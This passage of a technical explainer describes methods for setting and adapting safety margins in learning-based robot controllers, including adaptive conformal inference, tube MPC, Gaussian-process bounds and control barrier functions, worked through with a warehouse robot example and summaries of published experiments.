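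The engineer doesn't need the lower limit. Gui and colleagues extend their result to unequal limits, where the looser one determines how fast the cost grows. So without a lower limit, the cost grows no faster than √T even if the upper limit is strict.

In simulations of 250,000 steps, repeated 500 times, adaptive conformal inference accumulated disagreements faster than the new algorithm at all three values of β tested. But this count measures performance when conditions are stable. If the brakes wear, a quantile of all past scores reacts slowly because it still includes the old scores. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine a strict limit with accurate margins while conditions drift.

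### A filter that starts at its largest radius

The robot's margin is a single distance, but the same method works for a safety filter that evaluates camera images. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a filter that starts with a large precomputed margin and then adjusts it based on observed errors.

The filter uses a world model, a neural network trained on recorded runs. It compresses each set of camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. A second network, trained with a version of reachability analysis inside the world model, gives each latent state a safety value. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The second network learned from the world model's predictions, so errors in those predictions can make the safety value wrong.

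At each time step, the filter works as follows.

1. It computes the latent state from the new images and measures its distance from the predicted one. This distance is the score.
2. Adaptive conformal inference uses the scores so far to set a radius, which serves as the margin.
3. The filter predicts the next latent state and searches within the radius around it for the state with the lowest safety value.
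4. If that lowest value is at or below a threshold, a fallback controller takes over.

The radius is capped at q_max, which the researchers compute from a set of calibration runs. For each run, they find a level that a fraction 1 − α_traj of the prediction errors stay below. They then choose q_max so that a fraction 1 − α_cal of these levels lie below it. A new run starts with hardly any scores, so the filter uses q_max. As scores accumulate, the radius shrinks if the predictions are accurate.

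The cap keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing physical, but it weakens the guarantee, because the filter can't fully allow for errors larger than q_max. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps with an error larger than the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT),

where λ is the step size for adjusting the quantile and T is the number of time steps. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the last term is 17/T. In the hardware tests, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25 and the robot acted 15 times a second. After two seconds the bound is above 100%, so it excludes nothing. After ten seconds it is 56%, and it never falls below 45%. It also limits only prediction errors, not accidents.

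#### The three tests

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe uses the safety value without adaptation. UNISafe makes predictions with a group of networks and treats a situation as unsafe if the networks disagree too much. ACoFi, described in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), also uses adaptive conformal inference, but with a different score. ACoFi compares the safety value predicted for an action with an updated value computed after the next observation, using the same learned function for both.

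The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The world model had learned from 1,500 runs on a normal surface, but in the test the car crossed a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast. With the new filter, the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the fallback controller steered it past the obstacle, while the car crashed with the other filters.

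The two adaptive signals failed for different reasons. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the learned safety function was wrong in a consistent way, so its two values did not indicate danger. UNISafe's networks made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision. This is an illustration, not a statistical comparison, but it shows that a margin can adapt only to errors its score measures.

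In the second test, a simulated Franka Panda robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers computed a q_max of 2.0 from 100 calibration runs. With only the world model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When the researchers added errors by changing the time scale of the predictions or delaying the images by up to four steps, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often intervened so persistently that the arm stalled. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had without the added errors, partly because nobody had trained the main controller to resume after an intervention.

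In the third test, a real Franka Panda arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded actions from successful and failed throws and checked whether each filter rescued the failures without spoiling the successes. They ran 20 replays of each kind under each of three conditions for each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the new filter and UNISafe prevented most. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer throws than the new one.

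These results support adapting to observed errors, but each filter was tested on only 20 failed throws per condition. The recorded actions also couldn't respond to the filter's interventions, whereas a working controller would. This helped UNISafe, because the replays couldn't stall as the simulated arm had.

The test also doesn't show that a radius computed in simulation is safe on a real machine. The hardware q_max of 4.5 came from 30 recorded real runs, and the world model was trained on 500 runs in which a person steered the real arm. For a robot without such recordings, the engineer would have to compute the radius in simulation and enlarge it.

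Cao and Bansal state that their filter is reactive and doesn't formally guarantee safety. Once its radius shrinks below q_max, the filter becomes more cautious again only after larger prediction errors occur. The fallback controller can also break the exchangeability assumption, because its recovery movements may be absent from the calibration runs. The search brings computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

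### Starting without a margin

ACoFi starts with an adaptive margin of zero. Huriot and colleagues recommend a safe first action where possible, because the program has no scores yet. They describe early violations as feedback that makes the filter more conservative. Starting at zero is acceptable in a simulator, but on the warehouse robot it would mean collecting the first scores with little protection, which the margin set from simulation is meant to prevent.

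In Huriot and colleagues' own tests on a simulated car, ACoFi performed better than a filter with a fixed threshold. They ran each condition 16 times, for about 600 steps per run. When the steering varied at random, ACoFi reduced the average number of unsafe steps per run from 4.8 to 1.7. With normal steering and speed, the average fell from 1.2 to zero, and the fallback controller was active for 22 steps instead of 10.

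In a harder task, a car navigated among fixed and movable obstacles for 1,000 steps. It took an average of 140 unsafe steps per run with the fixed threshold, 36 with ACoFi at a target miss rate of 20%, and 20 with ACoFi at a target of 10%. But both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to about 1.2 with the fixed threshold and with ACoFi at the 20% target.

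In these tests, a step is "unsafe" if the learned safety value is too low, even if there is no collision. The filter and the measure of its performance therefore depend on the same function. If that function has a consistent error, as in the slippery-car test, the count of unsafe steps can also leave out dangerous ones. The long-run guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, has the same limitation.

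Cao and Bansal changed both the score and the starting value, so the comparison between the two filters doesn't isolate the benefit of a cautious start. On the slippery surface, ACoFi's main problem was its score. Testing both starting values with the same score would show how many failures the larger initial radius prevents.

### Weighting misses by their severity

In the standard rule, a one-centimetre overrun on empty floor raises the robot's margin by 19 mm, and so does a collision with a rack. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness. Their method replaces the value 1 for a miss with

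1 + βc,

where c is the cost of breaking a physical limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly severity counts. (This β is unrelated to the one in the work by Gui and colleagues.) An overrun that hits nothing has c = 0, so the correction is the same as before.

Wu and colleagues use this value to adjust a quantile, but it can also adjust a margin in metres. Suppose β = 10 and the robot hits a rack at moderate speed, with c = 0.5. The collision then counts as 6 misses, and the margin rises by 0.02 × (6 − 0.05) = 0.119 m instead of 0.019 m. At a target of 5%, 6 misses are as many as the robot is allowed in 120 stops. The margin increases only after the collision, so the initial margin still has to prevent the first one.

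The method guarantees that, in the long run, the system breaks its physical limits on at most a share α of occasions and the average harm is at most α/β. The engineer can therefore choose α to limit how often violations happen and β to limit the average harm. The proofs assume that prediction errors and harm are bounded and that the controller always has a permitted action, which in practice requires a reliable fallback such as emergency braking.

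Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems whose behaviour changed over time, and in each they rewarded the controller for approaching or exceeding the limits. On all four, the cost-aware method had fewer violations and a lower average cost than the standard rule at the same target. The table shows three results for MountainCar, a task in which a car in a valley should move as fast as possible within limits on its speed and position. Each result comes from one run of 10,000 steps, and a lower task score is better.

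| Method | Target α | Share of steps outside the limits | Average cost | Task score (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware rule | 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard rule | 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

With both rules set to a 10% target, the cost-aware rule had about three quarters fewer violations than the standard rule, and its task score was about 7% worse. But the standard rule with a 1% target beat it on all three measures. Much of the improvement may therefore come from greater overall caution, which an engineer can also get by lowering α. However, lowering α doesn't separately limit average cost, and it makes the margin fall more slowly after every clean stop.

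## Reducing the margin by learning the system's dynamics

Promotion tests and adaptive rules use only the scores, so they can show that 0.30 m is enough but not why. An engineer can also use the measurements to learn how the robot brakes. Each stop makes some models of the brakes and floor less plausible, and the engineer recomputes the margin to cover only those that are still plausible.

The robot's initial margin of 0.55 m covers every deceleration down to about 1.29 m/s². If the logged stops rule out decelerations below 1.6 m/s², a margin of 0.25 m is enough at 2 m/s. The same limit gives margins for speeds at which the robot has never driven, such as 0.56 m at 3 m/s, which a quantile of scores from 2 m/s can't do. These margins are correct only if the deceleration doesn't depend on speed, so the method saves data by relying on this assumption.

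### Shrinking the disturbance set of a tube controller

A tube controller is a model predictive controller with a feedback rule that steers the real machine back towards the planned path. The tube is a region around the path that the machine stays inside under every disturbance in a given set. The margin for each limit is how far the tube extends from the path towards that limit.

*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) starts with an outer set that is known in advance to contain every possible disturbance but may be much too large. The method then learns a smaller one.

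1. The program measures each disturbance as the difference between the new state and the one the model predicted.
2. It finds the smallest copy of the outer set that has the same shape, lies inside the outer set and contains all the measured disturbances.
3. It shrinks the tube by the same factor and shifts it to match the position of the learned set.

Suppose the robot can drift up to 4 cm forwards or backwards from its planned position at each step, and feedback leaves half of any deviation after one step. The tube then extends 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 cm either way. If the measured drifts range from 1 cm backwards to 3 cm forwards, the learned set is half the size of the outer set and its centre is 1 cm forwards. The tube then shrinks to 4 cm either way, and its centre moves 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cm forwards. The margin towards the rack therefore falls from 8 cm to 4 + 2 = 6 cm.

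Rescaling the tube is much faster than computing a new one. With 3,200 stored measurements, the controller averaged 0.09 seconds per step on a laptop. Another method, which puts sampled disturbances directly into the planning problem, took 2.3 seconds.

The learned set may still be too small, because the largest disturbances may not have occurred yet. Let ε be the accepted chance that the next disturbance lies outside the set, γ the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, and d the number of state variables. The guarantee then needs at least

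1.58 × (ln(1/γ) + d)/ε

measurements. With two state variables and both chances at 5%, that is 159, which a robot that measures ten times a second collects in 16 seconds. But the measurements have to be independent. If a worn brake causes the same error at every step, 16 seconds of driving may contain little more information than a single measurement.

If the next disturbance lies inside the learned set, the margins stay the same and the rest of the current plan still works. If it lies outside, the program enlarges the set to include it, the limits move inwards, and the new planning problem may have no solution. So if the controller can find a plan now, then with confidence 1 − γ it has a probability of at least 1 − ε of finding one at the next step, but this guarantee doesn't cover a whole journey.

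After the program has replaced the outer set, the learned set can only grow, so the whole reduction happens at the start. It is largest when there are few measurements. The paper's simulations of one car following another show the danger. For each number of initial measurements, the researchers made 300 runs of 20 steps, starting close to the edge of the region where the controller could find a plan. With 10 measurements, 16% of the runs broke a limit, and the controller accepted a relative speed about 10% higher than with 2,000 measurements. With 100 or more measurements, no run broke a limit.

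The risk bounds printed beside these results are too low, because the calculation puts the number of state variables inside the logarithm. For 200 measurements, the paper lists a risk of 4.2%, but its theorem gives 5.8%. For 10 measurements, the theorem gives no guarantee. An engineer should therefore keep using the outer set until there are enough measurements according to the theorem's formula. The method assumes a linear system with known equations, exact measurements of the state, and disturbances whose distribution doesn't change.

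### A disturbance bound that varies with the state

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) learn a separate bound on the disturbance for each state. For example, a drone's own airflow can disturb it more near the floor than higher up. A learning controller normally flies the drone.

1. The program subtracts the acceleration the model predicts from the measured acceleration.
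2. It fits a Gaussian process to these differences, which gives an expected disturbance and a standard deviation for every state.
3. At each point on a grid of states, it sets the bound at the expected disturbance plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This gives 95% confidence at each state separately, but not at all states together.
4. Reachability analysis computes the safe set for these bounds and the best fallback action in each state. The learning controller can do anything inside the safe set, and the fallback controller takes over at its edge.

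As data accumulate, the program repeats the calculation. Each update can take seconds or minutes, during which the old bound may be wrong. Between updates, a confidence check therefore computes the probability, given all the measurements so far, that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback controller takes over, even when the machine is well inside the safe set.

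Suppose the warehouse robot's program estimates a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the bound runs from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s². A few weak stops then lower the estimate to 1.65 m/s² with the same standard deviation. The probability that the true value lies within the old bound falls from 95% to 68%. If the threshold were 80%, the fallback controller would take over until the program had computed a larger margin.

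The check is local. It guarantees only that the fallback action will keep or improve the computed safety value at that moment, with at least the calculated probability. Fisac and colleagues also derive a global check, but it requires a joint probability over many states, and their numerical methods can handle only about 25 points. Neither check is fully sensitive to unexpected measurements, because between updates these shift the estimated disturbance but don't increase the estimated uncertainty, which depends only on where the program has measured.

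#### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on small quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. In one flight, the learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The fallback controller, which allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s² in the model's acceleration, applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its intended path. The error bound stayed at 1.5 m/s² throughout this flight.

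In another flight, the program replaced the 1.5 m/s² bound with one learned from the first 10 seconds of data. This reduced the margin too far, making the safe set too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the new limits, and the confidence check brought in the fallback controller several times, which kept the drone away from the floor. A bound learned from 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check didn't intervene again.

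The researchers also switched on a fan about 45 seconds into a flight. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. With the confidence check, the drone retreated from the disturbed air and stayed off the ground. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the fallback controller allowed for errors of up to 2 m/s². The researchers had turned off updates to the safe set, so the flight shows that the check can detect a wrong bound, but not that the program can learn a correct one in the wind.

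### Certifying each action with a backup plan

A grid of states becomes impractical for systems with many state variables. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) avoids the grid by using a safety filter that computes a backup plan at every step. The plan must end in a state the engineer already knows to be safe, such as driving straight along the middle of the road. The filter allows the proposed action if it can be the first step of such a plan, and otherwise applies the closest action that can.

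The plan keeps a margin with two parts. The first part covers errors in the model. Bayesian linear regression fits this linear model and gives a probability distribution for its coefficients, and the filter allows for the worst case within a region that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. The second part covers random noise, also with a chosen probability. The two probabilities multiply, so 99% for each gives about 98% for the total margin.

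Wabersich and colleagues prove that the system respects each limit with the chosen probability at every time step, if a backup plan exists at the start and the model's error is bounded, even when the noise is unbounded. Each new plan continues from the model's predicted state instead of the measured one, so a large gust can't leave the planning problem without a solution. The feedback rule corrects the deviation between the two states. Because the probability applies to each time step separately, the chance of at least one violation on a long journey can be much higher than 2%.

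The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that learned to follow a winding path while staying within 1 m of the road's centre. From 30 seconds of driving data, they computed a 98% margin of 0.13 m, so the plan had to stay within 0.87 m of the centre. The margin on acceleration was more restrictive and lowered the plan's maximum from 2 to 0.44 m/s². In the first 30 attempts, the car never left the road with the filter but often did without it. With the filter, the car learned slightly more slowly and its final performance was slightly worse. The test supports the method in practice, but the proof doesn't fully cover it because the regression assumes a linear system and the car is nonlinear.

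With more measurements, the engineer can compute a smaller margin. The proof assumes that the real and planned states are identical at the start, so after changing the margin the engineer should restart the plan from the measured state and check that a backup plan exists. For the warehouse robot, the easiest time to do this is while it stands still at a charging point. The engineer can also make the filter less restrictive by treating states on earlier successful plans as known safe end points.

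### Updating the margin by regression after every stop

Bayesian regression can also update the margin after every stop, because the result of one calculation is the starting point for the next. Suppose the engineer expects the robot's average deceleration to be 1.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.15, and expects individual stops to vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal, the 95% margin for the next stop is 0.43 m. Nine stops that average 1.8 m/s² reduce it to 0.23 m, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.22 m.

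A promotion test would need at least 59 stops. The regression needs fewer because it assumes that the distribution has a particular shape and that the model includes every quantity that affects braking. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression becomes overconfident if the model uses the wrong quantities. Suppose the nine stops were all with light loads, the model leaves out load, and the robot decelerates at only 1.5 m/s² with a heavy load. The robot then needs a margin of 0.33 m with a heavy load, and it overruns the regression's margin at every heavy stop. The engineer can guard against this by treating the regression's margin as a candidate and testing it in a promotion test that includes heavy loads.

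### Neural Barriers and the empty calibration set

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that updates both its model and its margin during operation. A neural network learns the difference between a simple model and the real machine. A weighted conformal calculation, which gives recent scores more weight, then sets a margin for the network's error. The controller uses a control barrier function to choose actions that would be safe for any error within the margin. In the published design, the controller acts 100 times a second, the margin changes 10 times a second, and the network changes twice a second.

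The published algorithm starts with a margin of zero. Whenever a new network arrives, the algorithm empties the calibration set, because the old scores measured the old network's errors. The previous margin stays in force until the program has a new score. That margin may be too small if the new network is worse than the old one.

When new scores arrive, the conformal formula adds some protection by reserving part of the total weight for an infinite score. If the recent scores have nearly equal weights, the margin is infinite until there are nine scores for a coverage target of 90%, or two for a target of 60%. At 120 measurements a second, nine scores take less than a tenth of a second to collect. However, an infinite margin leaves the controller with no permitted action, and Pan and colleagues do not describe a separate fallback controller for that case.

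Until the first scores arrive, there is no earlier margin to keep, so the only protection is the barrier function, which uses the initial model and makes no allowance for that model's error. In simulation, coverage began below the 60% target and reached it after about 1,000 measurements, or 10 seconds. Pan and colleagues' remedy is to train the first network on enough data before using it.

They tested this on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 m/s and had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The coverage target was 90%. The table gives averages over five flights for each controller.

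| Controller | Share of time closer than 1 m | Average distance beyond the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learned network | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive barrier function with a constant disturbance model | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network trained on at least 500 measurements | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network trained on at least 2,400 measurements | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
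| Neural Barriers, network trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |

Waiting for 2,400 measurements took 20 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for 500, but it cut the violations by nearly three quarters. On average, the drone's closest approach was about 12 cm inside the limit after the short wait and less than 1 cm inside after the long one. Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case bound did, but it also led to more violations.

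These flights used an approximate margin, which estimates the true acceleration from successive measurements. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version without this approximation, but its margin is much larger. In a simulation with a changing disturbance and one obstacle, the robot kept an average distance of 2.62 m with the proven margin and 0.36 m with the approximate one. With the worst-case controller it kept 1.59 m, so in this test learning brought no benefit when used with the proven margin.

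The calibration set on the real drone held only the last second of measurements. This lets the margin react quickly, but when the drone flies from calm air into wind, its first margin there is computed from scores collected in calm air. An engineer using the algorithm could start from a margin set in simulation instead of zero and keep it as a minimum until the calibration set contains enough varied scores. When a new network arrives, the old network and its margin could stay in control while the new one runs alongside and collects enough scores of its own. For the warehouse robot, that is the usual minimum of 19.

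### Why cautious driving can teach the model little

Measurements rule out a model only if the machine has operated in conditions where the model's predictions differ from the machine's behavior. Suppose the engineer fits the robot's deceleration as a linear function of load and bars heavy loads until their margin is known. After 40 stops with loads spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg, the fit predicts a deceleration of 1.7 m/s² at 300 kg, but with so much uncertainty that the 95% margin at that load is 0.41 m. If half of the 40 stops had been with an empty robot and half with 300 kg, the margin would be 0.31 m. A thousand more stops with loads up to 100 kg would also narrow the prediction, but only if the relationship stays linear up to 300 kg.

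The methods above depend on informative data to different degrees. Wabersich and colleagues assume that the engineer has collected such data, for example by adding test signals to the controls. A Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks only near states the machine has visited. The rigid tube method can use any measurement, but only because it assumes that disturbances have the same distribution everywhere.

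A fallback controller can also limit what a system learns. In Fisac and colleagues' free-fall test, the fallback controller intervened so often at first that learning slowed. Measurements taken during those interventions showed little about how the drone would fly under the learning controller's commands. They could still have helped estimate the disturbance, which the framework assumes doesn't depend on the action.

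An engineer can often get informative data without accepting more risk. How the warehouse robot brakes with a heavy load doesn't depend on how close the rack is, so it can practise hard stops with that load with five metres of clear floor ahead. This doesn't work when the unknown effect occurs only in a particular place. A drone can measure the air near the floor only by flying there, and the robot can learn about the wet patch at the loading door only by braking on it, slowly at first and with the 0.55 m margin still applied.

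## How a margin becomes wrong during the change-over, and how to catch it

The warehouse robot's 0.30 m margin passed its promotion test on stops from 2 m/s. Suppose the warehouse's software ties the speed limit to the margin, so that the limit rises steadily from 2 m/s at a margin of 0.55 m to 2.5 m/s at 0.30 m. Once the engineer promotes the candidate, the robot drives faster than it did in any logged stop. The errors that weak brakes cause grow with the square of the speed, so the margin should now be 0.30 × (2.5/2)² = 0.47 m.

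At 2.5 m/s, a margin of 0.30 m gives no more protection than 0.19 m did at 2 m/s. If the robot missed in 5% of its stops with a 0.30 m margin at the lower speed, and each centimetre of lost margin adds about half a percentage point, it misses in about 10% of its stops at the higher speed. The log accurately described the robot's behaviour before the promotion, but the promotion changed that behaviour.

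Recalibrating after each change solves the problem only slowly. If the engineer enlarges the margin to 0.47 m, the speed limit falls to 2.16 m/s, and recalibrating on the new stops gives a margin of 0.35 m. At 0.35 m the limit rises to 2.4 m/s, where the robot needs 0.43 m. The changes in the margin get smaller, but every second margin is too small.

The engineer can detect the fault by comparing the speeds, loads and routes after a promotion with those in the log that justified it. For the robot, the simplest remedy is to keep the limit at 2 m/s until stops from higher speeds have been tested separately. For many other machines, nobody has a formula for how behaviour affects the errors.

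Adding a margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state variable, x, that must not fall below zero. The model has the direction of the control wrong, so an action that it predicts will raise x lowers it. The calibration controller happens to push the real x upwards, so every calibration run is safe. The engineer takes the 90% quantile of the model's errors in those runs and builds it into a control barrier function. The new controller tries to keep this margin by pushing hard in the direction that the model treats as safe, and x falls below zero in every run. The harder push also makes the model's error larger than in any calibration run.

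### Limiting how far each update can go

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, first developed their remedy for a car among pedestrians, who react to how the car drives. The machine works in episodes. During an episode the margin r stays fixed, and the program collects a batch of scores and computes a high quantile q from them. The next margin, r′, has to satisfy

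r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The last term is an allowance for the change in behaviour. The number κ limits how much any score can rise for each metre by which the margin changes, so a bigger change requires a bigger allowance. If κ is less than 1, the smallest margin that satisfies the condition is

- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, which reduces the margin, and
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is greater than r, which enlarges it.

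For the robot, κ = 0.75 is large enough over the whole range of speeds. Starting from r = 0.55 m and q = 0.30 m, the rule gives (0.30 + 0.75 × 0.55)/1.75 = 0.41 m. The speed limit then rises to 2.29 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 0.39 m, so the new margin is sufficient. The next update gives 0.40 m, which is what the robot needs at the resulting speed of 2.3 m/s. The rule therefore settles at 0.40 m without using a margin that is too small.

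The rule enlarges a margin much faster than it reduces one. With κ = 0.75, a margin that is 10 cm too large shrinks by about 6 cm, while one that is 10 cm too small grows by 40 cm. The robot needs less than 40 cm, because a larger margin slows it down and so reduces its errors. But the rule uses only the size of κ, not its sign, and in another system a larger margin could increase the errors.

#### What the guarantee assumes

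If the assumptions hold, with confidence 1 − δ the next controller's score stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. The quantile q includes a correction for one fixed calibration set, like the one Lee and colleagues use. At a target miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the robot therefore needs about 600 stops per episode.

The guarantee holds only if the runs in each episode are independent and start from the same distribution of conditions. The filter must always find a permitted action, and the machine must not change, so the guarantee doesn't cover worn brakes. The 2025 method also needs a safe first margin, which for the robot is the 0.55 m from simulation.

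Finding κ is the hardest part. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the actions change when the margin changes, and how much the errors change when the actions change. If the speed limit jumped from 2 to 2.5 m/s at one margin, no finite κ would cover the jump. The theoretical bound on the errors' sensitivity also grows exponentially with the length of a run. Engineers can instead estimate this sensitivity from data, but the chance that the estimate is too low reduces the overall confidence.

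The margin is proven to approach its ideal value only when κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors shrink. The confidence level applies to each episode separately, so an engineer who plans many updates needs an error budget like the one for promotion tests.

#### The simulated tests

In the 2025 car test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the program that predicted the pedestrian's path ignored this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 runs. With the update rule, the margin fell to about 0.78 (in the same units, the car had to stay 0.8 from the pedestrian), and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Setting the margin to the latest quantile without the allowance made coverage drop to almost zero in the early episodes, and it recovered only once the margin settled. Two methods that kept using an old quantile ended with margins of about 0.54 and almost no coverage.

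In a second test, one quadcopter flew among five others. The margin started at 8 m, and the first quantile was 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the rule reduced the margin only to 3.82 m at first, but by the fifth update it was 1.02 m. It fell below the first quantile because the change in behaviour reduced the errors. There were no collisions with any method, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other quadcopters' training in avoiding collisions.

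The 2026 tests applied the rule to control barrier functions and similar controllers, where r is a bound on the model's error instead of a distance. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to get through a maze of 17 round obstacles. The table gives the results from the last of 20 episodes. Each episode had 500 evaluation runs and a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Final bound r | Coverage | Runs without a collision |
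|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26% |
| Quantile computed once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Latest quantile, no allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Update rule, κ = 0.3 | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the update rule met the coverage target, but the other two methods that used a margin also prevented every collision. The feedback made little difference in a test with an inverted pendulum, where the same three methods ended with bounds of about 0.53 and kept the pendulum stable in every run. The tests therefore support the rule as a way of keeping a margin statistically valid, but they don't show that it prevents accidents on real machines.

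### When the scores come from the wrong mix

A margin can also be wrong when the robot's behaviour hasn't changed, if the engineer puts simulated and real scores in one calibration set. During the change-over most of the scores are simulated, so the combined miss rate can be low even when the real miss rate is high. Suppose a set contains 950 simulated stops and 50 real ones. If the margin misses in 40 of the simulated stops and 10 of the real ones, the combined miss rate is 5%, but the real miss rate is 20%.

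To catch this, the engineer has to count misses separately for each source. With a valid margin, only about one in 6,000 sets of 50 new real stops would contain 10 or more misses. The engineer can fix the problem by computing a margin from each source and using the larger one until there are enough real scores to run a promotion test on them alone.

The real scores may be too favourable. Engineers usually start a new robot where the risk is lowest, for example in a dry aisle with light loads. Supervision can also remove the worst cases from the log. Suppose that in 12 of 200 approaches a supervisor presses the stop button because the robot seems too fast, and the software discards those approaches as incomplete. The log then shows 8 misses in 188 approaches, or 4.3%. If all 12 discarded approaches would have been misses, the true rate is 10%.

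The engineer can detect the problem by comparing the log with the work orders. If heavy loads make up 5% of the logged stops but 30% of the planned work, the engineer can't use the log to justify a margin for the planned work. The robot should keep its 0.55 m margin in each condition until that condition has passed its own test of at least 59 stops. The engineer should count an interrupted stop as a miss unless they can show that it wasn't one.

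Some events appear in neither the simulation nor the real data. Suppose a forklift leaks oil on the robot's route, affecting one stop in 2,000, and nobody thought to add oil to the simulator. There is a 61% chance that none of 1,000 real stops is on oil. Even if one is logged, a single score hardly moves a 95% quantile, and the robot could slide three metres on the oil and still meet its 5% target.

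This fault has no visible sign before the first oily stop, and collecting enough data to rule it out is slow. To show with 95% confidence that such an event affects fewer than one stop in 2,000, the engineer would need about 6,000 stops without one. It is faster to ask drivers and mechanics what has gone wrong before, add those events to the simulator, and test them on the real robot at low speed. Where a slide could injure someone, protection has to come from a worst-case bound or a physical barrier.

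### Drift after the margin has shrunk

A large margin also absorbs unplanned changes. With a margin of 0.30 m, the robot may take up to 1.30 m to stop from 2 m/s. If wear reduces the deceleration by 10%, a stop that used the full 1.30 m now takes 1.44 m and needs a margin of 0.44 m. The initial margin of 0.55 m would have covered a reduction of up to 16%. Wear that was harmless before the promotion can therefore cause misses afterwards.

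The average score gives an earlier warning than the number of misses because every stop contributes to it. Suppose the average stop takes 1.15 m, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Brakes that are 5% weaker add 6 cm to the average. The average of 20 stops has a standard error of only 2.2 cm, so the shift is easy to detect. The miss rate rises only from 5% to about 8%, a change that would rarely be detectable in 20 stops.

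To correct for drift, the engineer can compute the margin from recent scores only. A window of 200 stops tracks wear better than one of 2,000, but its quantile varies more by chance. If the average score keeps rising, a mechanic should inspect the brakes, because a larger margin compensates for the wear only until the wear gets worse.

### Errors that nobody can measure in operation

All these checks work only if the score includes the error that matters. Suppose shiny pallet wrap makes the robot's laser scanner measure a rack as 20 cm farther away than it is. The robot's software computes the stopping distance from two scanner readings, one before and one after braking. If both contain the same error, the error cancels out. The score looks normal, but the robot stops 20 cm closer to the rack than it should.

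An independent measurement, such as a weekly check with a tape measure on the floor, can reveal such an error. Between checks, the engineer can enlarge the margin when the sensor readings look unfamiliar. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) does this for neural networks that estimate an obstacle's position from laser scans or camera images.

Before deployment, their program compares the network's estimates with the true positions. It divides each error by that measurement's uncertainty score and keeps the largest ratio. In operation the true position is unknown, so the program multiplies this ratio by the current uncertainty score to get the margin. If the largest ratio is 3 cm per unit of uncertainty, a score of 5 gives a margin of 15 cm. A control barrier function then uses this margin to limit the robot's actions.

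Yun and Azizan tried two sources for the uncertainty score. One was the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and measures how much a new input differs from the network's training data.

In the first test, the network had learned from round obstacles with a radius of at most 0.5 m. A simulated racing car then had to drive past squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2.0 m. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per method.

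| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for sensing errors | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera in artificial fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF.

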